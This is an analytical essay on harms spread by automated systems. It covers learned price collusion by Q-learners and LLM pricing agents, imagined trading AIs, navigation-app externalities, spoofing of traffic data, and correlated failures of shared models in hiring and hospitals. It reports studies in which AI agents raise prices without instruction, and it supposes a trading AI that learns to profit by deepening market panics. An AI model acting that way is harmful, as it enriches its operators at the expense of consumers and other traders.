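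The other route depends on a bias in how the programs learn, and it appears when random trading makes prices too noisy for them to infer what the others did. The profit on an order is its size multiplied by the gap between the asset's value and its price, so a random price swing affects a large order more than a small one. If a large order does badly by chance, the program lowers its estimate of how profitable such orders are and stops placing them, so the estimate stays too low. After a lucky result, the program places more large orders, and later results correct the estimate. The errors that remain therefore mostly discourage aggressive trading. Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The second doesn't require the programs to monitor or retaliate against each other, and it is close to what Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think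 happens between the simulated shops.

Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described an earlier version of these results in a speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). In some conditions the programs earned almost as much as a full cartel, prices contained less information, and the market was less liquid. Less informative prices are a worse guide to where to invest. Lower liquidity would also raise g, the feedback strength in the crash model, though this is an inference, since the simulation was of collusion, not crashes.

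Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the researchers themselves say there is no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about ordinary usage, and perhaps about blame. But the simulated speculators gain at other traders' expense, whatever we call the behaviour.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software that learns from data became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from prices. As Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in an article with the same title, the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to oil prices,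 and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy such software may differ from the rest in other ways. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, which should depend mainly on head office and less on local conditions. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all of them adopted, but did not rise where only some did. Pump prices rise by a much smaller percentage than margins. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre that sold for €1.40, a 40% increase in its margin would add about 3 cents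 to the price.

Better demand forecasting alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should also help stations without competitors. Clark and Ershov also report that after every station in a market had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise immediately. Immediate matching removes most of the reward for undercutting. A simple fixed rule could also produce this behaviour, so the finding doesn't show that the software learned to collude as in the simulations. The researchers never saw the code and couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

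A supplier of pricing software shared by competitors could raise prices without any learned strategy, by pooling its customers' data and giving them all similar recommendations. Tenants alleged roughly this in more than 20 American lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords.

### How far the simulations carry over

The simulated programs learn very slowly. With settings at the midpoint of the range tested, those of Calvano and his colleagues took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down. That is ten days if prices change every second, eight years if they change every five minutes, and 97 years if they change every hour. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), German petrol prices change about once an hour, so a slow Q-learner that started untrained on live prices can't have caused the rise in margins there.

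However, Calvano and colleagues found that profits started to rise long before learning was complete, and firms can train a program in simulation before they use it. The rematching experiments suggest that much of this training would be lost against an unfamiliar rival, though the programs relearned fairly quickly. Trading programs can run through millions of periods in days or even hours. The 2026 convergence study also tested a more advanced class of algorithms, which learned to collude much faster in a subset of runs. In those runs, each program's strategy was the best response to the other's, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that this was not true of nearly all their pairs.

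The results also depend heavily on the learning method. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), a review of the field, cites work in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. It also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Asker and colleagues found that prices fell to the competitive level when programs without foresight also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. But Hansen and colleagues got high prices from programs that could not punish.

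The number of available prices also matters, though researchers disagree about how much. Calvano's group still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 possible prices. In the 2026 replication, the average price with 100 options was only 24% of the way to the monopoly price, a profit gain of roughly 37%. Every pair in the replication trained for 2 million periods regardless of table size, so incomplete learning may explain some of the gap.

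The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. Firms usually use identical programs, see each other's prices perfectly and face steady demand. When Calvano's group let a competitor enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, and undercutting became profitable in many cases. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) describes an experiment that matched a Q-learner with a faster-learning program based on a neural network. The faster program exploited the slower one instead of colluding with it.

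The objection about training time is weaker for language models, because they can set prices from written instructions without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. When Fish and colleagues had language models set prices in a repeated market, the models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that such agents are more plausible candidates for real use than Q-learners, which need long training and may be exploitable by competitors. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another form of collusion, in a 2024 experiment where firms run by language models divided up a market by specializing in different products, again without communicating.

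These experiments have the same weakness as the earlier ones if every firm uses a near-identical agent. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines which differences between firms would disrupt collusion, using pricing agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. A language model is a general system even when it only sets prices, so these results are only indirect evidence about narrow products.

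### Hall's two imagined traders

In his 2024 speech, Hall considered what might happen if deep neural networks chose and carried out trading strategies themselves. He invented two such systems, which he named Val and Flo. Neither existed. He called the speech an extended thought experiment and said the risks came from possible future systems "rather than anything I am seeing in the market today". He cited a Dutch regulator's survey which found that trading firms used machine learning widely, but mostly in the form of simple regression models. (Dou and colleagues have since noted that US regulators approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, which is a much more limited use than Hall had in mind.)

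**Val** trades on value. It uses economic and financial data to estimate what an asset is worth, then buys what looks cheap and sells what looks expensive. If it does this better than people, investors move their money to it, and human value traders lose their funding and leave the market. Prices become more accurate in normal times, but the market loses the traders who might have disagreed with Val. As more money goes into the same strategy, funds must also borrow more to maintain their returns. Hall compares this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which almost collapsed in 1998 after financial crises in Asia and Russia.

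He also worries that neural networks can be confidently wrong. In one experiment, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network then classified the animal as a gibbon with high confidence. A tiny change in market prices might similarly switch a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell", and a person would struggle to tell whether the model had made an error or found a real signal.

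A single model's error does limited damage if other models make different ones. Suppose that N models trade equal amounts, that each one's orders contain a random error of typical size σ, and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The typical size of their average error is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

| Correlation ρ | Typical average error with 100 models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ |
| 0.1 | 0.33σ |
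| 0.5 | 0.71σ |
| 1 | σ |

If 100 models make independent errors, the average of their estimates has a typical error one-tenth that of a single model. A correlation of only 0.1 between their errors more than triples the error of the average. Adding more models then barely helps, because the error can't fall below about 32% of a single model's. The risk of herding therefore depends much more on how similar the models are than on how many there are.

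Hall's intuition is that trading models would become similar. Once firms agree on the best way to build a model, and models can use all the available data, a firm gains little by paying for a different approach. He admits that he isn't certain, since models with different data and time horizons might differ as much as people do. He also thinks it quite possible that AI would make markets more diverse at first and less diverse later. He doesn't measure ρ for trading models in use, so this remains a plausible conjecture.

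**Flo** trades on the behaviour of other traders. If it predicts that a large fund will have to keep selling, it sells too, even if the asset is already cheap. Some existing high-frequency programs do a simple version of this by analysing the orders waiting in the market, or by placing small orders to see how others respond. Hall thinks a more capable system, trained alongside others like it, could learn to collude as Dou's simulated speculators did.

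It might also learn that it earns most when markets are unstable. Val loses money when conditions suddenly change, but Flo could profit from forced selling and so gain by making it worse. Q-learning could produce this behavior without anything like a plan, because its update credits an action with the value of the state that follows. If selling into a falling market tends to lead to a panic, and panics are profitable, the estimated value of selling rises. This tendency might be invisible on an ordinary day.

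A real system might never learn this strategy, because panics are rare and a program can learn only from those in its training data or simulations. Its orders would also have to be large enough to affect the market. But human traders already have the same incentive, which is one reason there are rules against market abuse. Hall suggests training systems like Flo to follow those rules.

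## How route guidance moves harm around a road network

Unlike the simulated traders, which had to learn how to profit at other people's expense, a route planner can slow other drivers down just by showing each user the quickest road. Every car makes a road a little slower for the rest, and mathematicians had worked out many of the consequences before navigation apps existed.

### Equilibrium and optimum

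Traffic is in **user equilibrium** when no driver could arrive sooner by switching routes. The routes in use between two places then all take equally long, and unused routes take at least as long. The **system optimum** is the pattern of traffic with the least total travel time and so, for a fixed number of drivers, the least average travel time.

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, expect real city traffic to be closer to the equilibrium than to the optimum. Drivers don't bear the delay they cause others, so the equilibrium usually wastes time. A textbook, *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), explains that people call the equilibrium assumption "greedy" because a driver will switch routes to save one minute even if that delays everyone else by an hour in total.

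An app that gives each user the fastest route pushes traffic towards user equilibrium. The result may be better or worse than before, since drivers without an app aren't at the optimum either.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everyone's journey take longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, some through A and some through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and take x/100 minutes when x cars use them. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, because otherwise some would save time by switching routes, so each journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

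The city now builds a link from A to B, so short that it takes no time to drive. A driver at A can reach End in 20 minutes by the link and the second narrow road, instead of 45 by the wide one. Other drivers do the same and the narrow roads fill up, but even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is still less than 45. Everyone ends up driving Start–A–B–End, which takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody goes back to an old route, because it would take 85 minutes.

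| Pattern of traffic | Each old route | Route over the link | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link, equilibrium | 2,000 drivers, 65 min | none | 65 min |
| Link, equilibrium | 0 drivers (would take 85 min) | 4,000 drivers, 80 min | 80 min |
| Link, optimum | 1,750 drivers, 67.5 min | 500 drivers, 45 min | 64.7 min |

To find the optimum, let y drivers use the link and divide the rest evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 + y/2 cars. One more driver who switches to the link swaps a 45-minute road for a narrow one, and saves

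45 − (2,000 + y/2)/100 = 25 − y/200 minutes.

The same driver delays each car already on that narrow road by a hundredth of a minute, for a total of 20 + y/200 minutes. This delay equals the driver's own time saving at y = 500. Beyond that point, each driver who switches delays others by more than they save themselves. The last of the 4,000 saves 5 minutes and delays the others by 40 minutes in total.

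Average travel time at equilibrium is 80 minutes, about 1.24 times the optimum of 64.7 minutes. The optimum is only 19 seconds per driver better, on average, than having no link, and it isn't stable. It requires 3,500 drivers to spend 22.5 minutes longer on the road than the other 500, and any of the 3,500 would switch if an app showed them the fastest route.

### How much time the equilibrium can waste

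Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that this waste has a limit. If every road's travel time has the form ax + b, where x is the traffic on it and neither a nor b is negative, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum. The limit applies to networks of any size, and Braess's ratio of 1.24 is fairly close to it.

Lecture notes from Georgia Tech show that a two-road example by the economist Arthur Pigou reaches a ratio of exactly 4/3. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who choose it. Since the second road never takes more than an hour, everyone ends up on it and the journey takes an hour. If half the drivers used each road, the average journey would take 45 minutes.

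Delays on real roads rise more steeply than ax + b as traffic approaches capacity. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a common formula for this:

t = t₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (f/c)⁴)

Here t₀ is the travel time on an empty road, f is the flow of traffic and c is the road's capacity. A road at capacity takes 15% longer than an empty one, and a road at twice its capacity takes 3.4 times as long. A fourth power also weakens the guarantee. If Pigou's second road takes x⁴ hours, everyone still takes it at equilibrium and spends an hour travelling. The optimum puts about two-thirds of drivers there, and the average trip takes 28 minutes. The ratio of the two average times is 2.15 and grows without limit as the power rises.

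Longer journeys are costly but rarely kill anyone. The danger depends more on which roads carry the diverted traffic and what is happening on them.

### Simulations of growing app use

Thai, Laurent and Bayen (2017), in *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*, divided the drivers on a map of Los Angeles into two groups. Guided drivers took the quickest route. Unguided drivers had limited knowledge of the network and favoured high-capacity roads, which they expected to be safe and fast. The researchers calculated the traffic equilibrium for different shares of guided drivers.

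According to a passage from the paper reprinted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), guidance could raise the distance driven on local roads by 340,000 vehicle-miles an hour. This was a threefold increase in traffic on low-capacity roads, while driving on high-capacity roads fell by only 10% and total distance driven also fell. The relative increase was so large because the small streets had carried so little traffic before. The change helped the city as a whole but harmed the people who lived on those streets.

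Most of this effect may occur even if only a minority of drivers use apps. Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017), in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, simulated the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles and two parallel main streets, with 27,500 vehicles an hour. With no app users, most cars stayed on the congested freeway while the streets were fast. At about 17% app use, all three routes took the same time. Cabannes found a similar figure, 18%, for an invented network with one highway and two side roads. Above that share, more app users made no difference, because nobody could save time by switching.

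His simulation of the Los Angeles network was much larger, with 96,077 pairs of origins and destinations. The time the average driver could still save by changing routes, which is zero at equilibrium, fell steadily as app use rose from 0 to 100%. On one busy trip, from near Compton to just north of Burbank, almost all app users took the same shortcut until app use reached 35%, by which point it was no faster than the alternatives.

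Route guidance can raise or lower total delay, depending on which routes drivers would take without it. Cabannes shows this with two versions of a small Braess network that have the same roads, the same app and 100 cars each. In one version, drivers without the app know only the route over the connecting link, so they all take it. Under his travel-time formulas, each journey takes 4.25 time units when no one has the app and 3.75 when everyone does. In the other version, drivers without the app don't know the link exists, and each journey takes 3.5 time units when no one has the app and 3.75 when everyone does.

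App users can also crowd onto a quick road until it becomes slow. In a more detailed simulation of the I-210 area, with over 75,000 vehicles entering each hour, Cabannes varied app use from 10% to 90% among drivers making the same trip. The average gain from switching mostly fell as app use grew, as before, but it rose slightly at 30%, 50%, 80% and 90%. The simulated app used past and current conditions without forecasting, so it sent many drivers onto roads that were no longer quick when they arrived. The app updated travel times every minute, and Cabannes warns that if it updated them every 20 minutes, drivers would keep joining a road long after it had jammed. Google's app uses predicted travel times, which should help if the predictions account for the app's own recommendations.

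*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (September 2026) describes an extreme case of overshooting. AI agents stood in for drivers and chose repeatedly between two roads. When plain numerical reports replaced an advisory that contained a warning, 96–100% of the agents moved at once to the road that had been almost empty. That road jammed, and the average journey in that round took 94–100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and journeys settled at 67–74 minutes. Human drivers vary more than copies of one agent, so this is better evidence about future fleets of driverless cars than about today's traffic.

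Exits are another bottleneck. Alexandre Bayen, a Berkeley engineer who worked on several of these studies, presented a simulation of a freeway accident in 2017. When 20% of drivers used apps, queues built up at the off-ramps and added to the congestion on the freeway itself (Route Fifty, 2018). Bagabaldo (2024), in *Navigating Urban Traffic*, simulated traffic in Fremont, a city near San Francisco, and concluded that a balanced mix of app users and other drivers can improve it. His measure of how much drivers would regret their routes fell as app use increased, but rose again when everyone used an app.

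### What happened on real roads

Cabannes found similar patterns in traffic data from the I-210. On 10 March 2014, the freeway and four alternative routes took almost the same time between 4 and 5 p.m., as they would at user equilibrium. Between 2013 and 2017, rush-hour traffic leaving the freeway rose by half at one exit and threefold at another. In 2017, Google Maps often suggested routes through both exits.

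The alternative routes also became about 20% slower from 2014 to 2015, adding roughly five minutes, while the freeway journey stayed at around 15 minutes. Drivers who left the freeway therefore slowed the side roads without making the freeway noticeably faster. Cabannes suggests that other drivers took their place on the freeway, or that too few of them left to shorten the journey there.

These data can't show how much of the change was due to apps. Road sensors count cars but don't record where each one came from or whether its driver was following an app's directions, and local demand was growing too. Vehicle location data are better for this purpose, and Cabannes cites a study that used them to estimate that 10% of the traffic that would normally take the I-680 freeway through Fremont used two local roads instead during the 2019 afternoon rush. Even this estimate doesn't establish that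 apps sent those drivers onto local roads, because a driver can know a shortcut without an app.

The best-known complaint came from Leonia, a New Jersey town of about 9,200 people. According to its mayor, traffic on Fort Lee Road rose from 4,000 vehicles a day in 2014 to 14,000 in 2017, on a type of road meant for fewer than 6,300. The town restricted non-residents' access. In 2014, a bus had struck and killed a pedestrian on the road. Cabannes mentions the death in his discussion of safety but has no evidence that an app sent the bus there or caused that day's traffic.

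App users seem to benefit. Arora et al. (2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps reduced its users' travel time by 6.5% and their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7% on average. For users whom the app moved to a different route, the reductions were 12.5% and 3.4%. The simulation used traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier than usual. The averages cover only app users, so they don't include the delay or noise experienced by residents of towns like Leonia.

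### Coordinated routing

A router could aim closer to the system optimum by sending some drivers on slightly slower routes. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016) modelled central routing that gave different weights to the common good, and found that a moderate weight was enough to save a significant amount of time.

Route guidance has also shown benefits in recent simulations. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) describes CityNav, a system for coordinating many cars. On a simulated New York road network, CityNav led to less congestion at the busiest points than a standard shortest-path algorithm. *Combining Cooperative Re-Routing with Intersection Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports that carbon dioxide emissions were 10.1% lower with a system that reroutes vehicles before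 traffic reaches a critical density. Both systems depend on cars following their directions.

Google tested a mild version on real drivers in a six-month experiment in ten large American cities (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). It chose about 100 congested road segments in each city. On some days the app worked as usual, and on others it favoured routes that avoided those segments but took a similar time and used similar types of road. Fewer than 2% of trips got a different recommendation. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that received extra cars.

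These gains are small. On a ten-minute stretch of road, 2% saves about 12 seconds and 0.35% saves about 2. But the experiment's design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, because each city served as its own control from one day to the next. The result also suggests that current routing isn't optimal, since moving a few trips made the average road faster. Arora and Kreidieh, who work for Google, describe the result as a benefit to all road users. The averages support that claim for traffic overall, but some peripheral roads took on more cars, and the account includes no accident figures. Bayen and Cabannes, who had documented the side effects of routing apps, collaborated on the experiment.

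### Evacuations

An empty road is usually a quick one, but during a wildfire it may be empty because it leads into the fire. As the Skirball Fire burned in Los Angeles in December 2017, the city's police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps, which were steering people onto open streets in neighbourhoods that were on fire. The fire killed nobody, so the case shows only that an app can recommend a potentially deadly road.

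The Camp Fire of November 2018 destroyed most of Paradise, a Californian town of about 26,000 people, and killed 85 people. Traffic jammed the few roads out of town, and some people died in or near their cars. The usual explanations are the speed of the fire, warnings that came late or never, and too little road capacity. Navigation apps might have helped by spreading cars across the exits, or done harm by sending them towards the flames, but there is no good evidence that they did either.

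Travel time is also the wrong objective in an evacuation, where the goal is to get the last car out before the fire arrives. People closest to the danger may need to go first, even if that lengthens the average journey. A planner that finds each user the quickest route does not make others wait for them. Google has added wildfire boundaries to Maps, which should help with the Skirball problem if the boundaries keep up with the fire.

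### Missing and unsafe roads

In September 2022 Philip Paxson died when he drove off a bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, that had collapsed about nine years earlier. His family sued Google, alleging that its app had directed him over the bridge and that local people had asked the company to correct the map. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs at the scene. In November 2024 three men died in Uttar Pradesh, India, when their car fell from an incomplete bridge. Police suspected that they had been following Google Maps, and opened a case against road engineers and an unnamed Google Maps official.

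The lawsuit and the police case are accusations, and neither proves that the app caused the deaths. Even if the accusations are right, each accident required both an outdated map and an open road that ended in a drop. A barrier would probably have saved all four people, even with the map out of date.

Apps can also direct drivers onto real roads that are bad choices. Baxter Street in Los Angeles has a gradient of 32%, and drivers at the top can't easily see oncoming cars. Cabannes recounts that residents began to report heavy through traffic in early 2018, and that some vehicles spun out into gardens. Apps had directed drivers there to avoid a nearby bottleneck. In May the city made two blocks of the street one-way to stop through traffic from driving uphill. The apps used arrival time as a proxy for a good route, which didn't account for the street's steepness or poor visibility.

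### False traffic data

Navigation apps infer traffic from users' phones, so people can trick them into showing traffic jams that don't exist. In 2014, two students at the Technion, an Israeli university, used software that imitated many users to create a false jam in the Google-owned navigation app Waze. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin while Google Maps showed heavy traffic on nearly empty streets.

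Route guidance uses slow-moving phones as a proxy for slow-moving cars, and the handcart supplied the phones without the cars. Neither stunt is known to have hurt anyone, and neither included a count of how many drivers changed their route. A false jam sends cars away from an open road. To draw cars into a dangerous place, an attacker would have to make that place look clear, which is harder when data from real phones there shows that they have stopped. An empty dangerous road would be easier to misrepresent, because there would be no real data to contradict the false data.

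### What it would take to kill thousands

A wrong map kills few people at a time because cars arrive one after another. Once a car has driven off the edge where a bridge is missing, the next driver may see the wreck, and the police will close the road when they hear of it. A crash involving a full coach following the same map could pass the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's SB 53. Thousands of deaths would require the same error in very many places, and drivers would have to miss it in each one.

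An evacuation is the more plausible setting for a single disaster, because many people are already in danger together. The app would have to send a large share of them onto the same wrong road, and the fire or flood would have to reach them before they could turn round or escape on foot. Police and fire crews would also have to fail to redirect them. Smoke and darkness make this more likely, since drivers can't see what is ahead. An attacker could make it worse with false data, but would have to be ready just as the fire or flood began.

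Road capacity limits the number of people that such an error could trap. A stationary car takes up about 7.5 metres, so a kilometre of one lane holds around 130 cars, or 270 people at two per car. Trapping 5,000 people would take about 19 kilometres of full lane, all of it in the path of the fire. In a large city, several roads together could reach that length. But low capacity also prevents people from leaving, so many people could die in a town with too few exits even if every app gave perfect advice. This would make it hard to separate the deaths caused by an app's error from those caused by a lack of roads.

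Routing could more easily contribute to thousands of deaths through harm that accumulates over time. *Introducing Mobility AI* (Arora and Kuznetsov, 2025) reports 38,585 traffic deaths in the United States in 2023. If route guidance raised that number by 1%, about 386 more people would die each year, and nearly 4,000 in a decade. Guidance could do this by moving cars off freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. But it can also shorten trips, and cars go more slowly on side streets, so it could instead reduce deaths overall.

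Even an experiment like Google's could easily miss a small change in road deaths. Suppose its ten cities had six road deaths a day in total. Over six months, there would be about 1,100 deaths, or 550 under each version of the app. Chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 33, or 6%, so a 1% effect would be far too small to detect, although across the whole country it would mean about one extra death every day.

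## How one faulty model does harm in many places at once

A fault in a hospital risk score can affect patients at every hospital that uses it, and some of these scores are used in hundreds of hospitals. Sharing a model doesn't necessarily make any one hospital's system more likely to fail, but it can make many of them fail at the same time.

### Separate models and a shared model

Suppose that 100 hospitals each use a model with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of hospitals with a failure is 100 × 0.01 = 1, whether each hospital has its own model or all of them share one. But a shared model has a 1% chance of failing at all 100 hospitals in the same year, which would almost never happen with separate models that fail independently.

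| | 100 independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | about 1 | about 10 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of 10 or more failures | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The shared model causes no failures in 99 years out of 100, so its past performance makes it look like the safer choice. In practice, hospitals using the same model have different patients and settings, so their failures are only partly correlated. Even a small correlation matters, as it does with similar trading models. A correlation of 0.1 between any two hospitals is enough to raise the standard deviation of yearly failures to 3.3.

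How much sharing a model matters depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If ten failures do ten times the harm of one, sharing a model doesn't change the average harm. But a hospital in trouble can often send patients to its neighbours, unless they are in trouble too, so simultaneous failures can do more harm than the same number of separate ones. If 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a model failure, one failure does one unit of harm, and harm grows with the square of the number of failures, then expected harm is about 2 units with independent models and 100 with a shared one. Sharing can also reduce harm, because a widely used model can have more data and testing behind it, and one repair fixes it everywhere.

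### A more accurate algorithm with worse results

A shared algorithm can also do harm without failing in any unusual way. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

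Suppose there are three candidates and only one is any good. A firm's own ranking puts the good candidate first 70% of the time, the algorithm puts her first 85% of the time, and both put her last otherwise.

- If both firms use their own rankings, they miss her only when both are wrong. One of them hires her with probability 1 − 0.3² = 91%, so each firm has a 45.5% chance.
- If one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to about 55%.
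- If both use the algorithm, one of them hires her 85% of the time, so each firm has a 42.5% chance.
- A firm that now goes back to its own ranking has a chance of only about 40%.

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. Their theorem covers a broad class of rankings under two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate.

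The loss in the example is small, and later work suggests this is typical. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss can only be modest if firms choose rationally whether to adopt the shared tool. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), results can improve drastically when firms account for their competitors instead of simply following the ranking. These results concern average hiring quality in normal conditions and don't address a sudden failure, or a person whom every employer rejects for the same reason.

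### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying from different suppliers would help if their models made different mistakes. The best measurements come from language models, so they are only indirect evidence about narrow products. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Competition to build the most accurate model may therefore make models' errors more alike.

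Random choice is a weak baseline for measuring shared errors, because models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question would coincide anyway. Most of the agreement above that estimate would have to come from something particular to the pair. On a scale where 0 is the expected agreement and 1 is the maximum, the average score was 0.167 for pairs whose writing patterns were most alike, as measured by file compression, and 0.086 for pairs whose patterns were least alike. The less similar pairs therefore shared fewer failures, but still more than expected. For a hospital or an employer, the comparison with random choice may be more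 relevant, because a mistake that all models are prone to is just as harmful as one that two models share for some other reason.

A model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether its answer is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports an exploratory test on 46 science questions in which GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some wrong answers that each gave consistently over repeated runs. The sample was too small to show that the models shared such answers more often than they would by chance.

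Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors affect job applicants. Twenty firms advertised the same job, and each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of that gap is reasonable, because unsuitable applicants should do badly everywhere, but a suitable applicant whom the models undervalue has few other firms to try.

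### A health score that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a wrong proxy in health care is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the algorithm's scores for patients of one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, according to the paper's full text in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

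The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. It did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm's scores understated how ill they were relative to White patients. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until this gap in illness closed, their share rose to 46.5%.

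The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This is encouraging because the fix only required a better choice of what to predict. However, the 84% comes from a test on existing data and doesn't measure what happened to patients afterwards.

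Nobody has counted how many people became sicker or died because the original score kept them out of the programmes. The programmes helped patients manage chronic illnesses, so any harm would have been gradual, spread over many hospitals, and much slower to attract attention than a crash at a single hospital.

### Sepsis alerts at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

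Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It still produced alerts for 18% of hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

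Epic disputed the conclusions. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company said its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives, and that the study's low threshold was bound to produce false alarms. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The AUCs differed partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers agreed that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient became ill.

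A low threshold can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold. But the model's performance varied at other hospitals, where AUCs ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The same software can be useful in one hospital and nearly useless in another, so its failures are far from perfectly correlated across sites. Each hospital therefore has to test the model itself to find out whether it works there.

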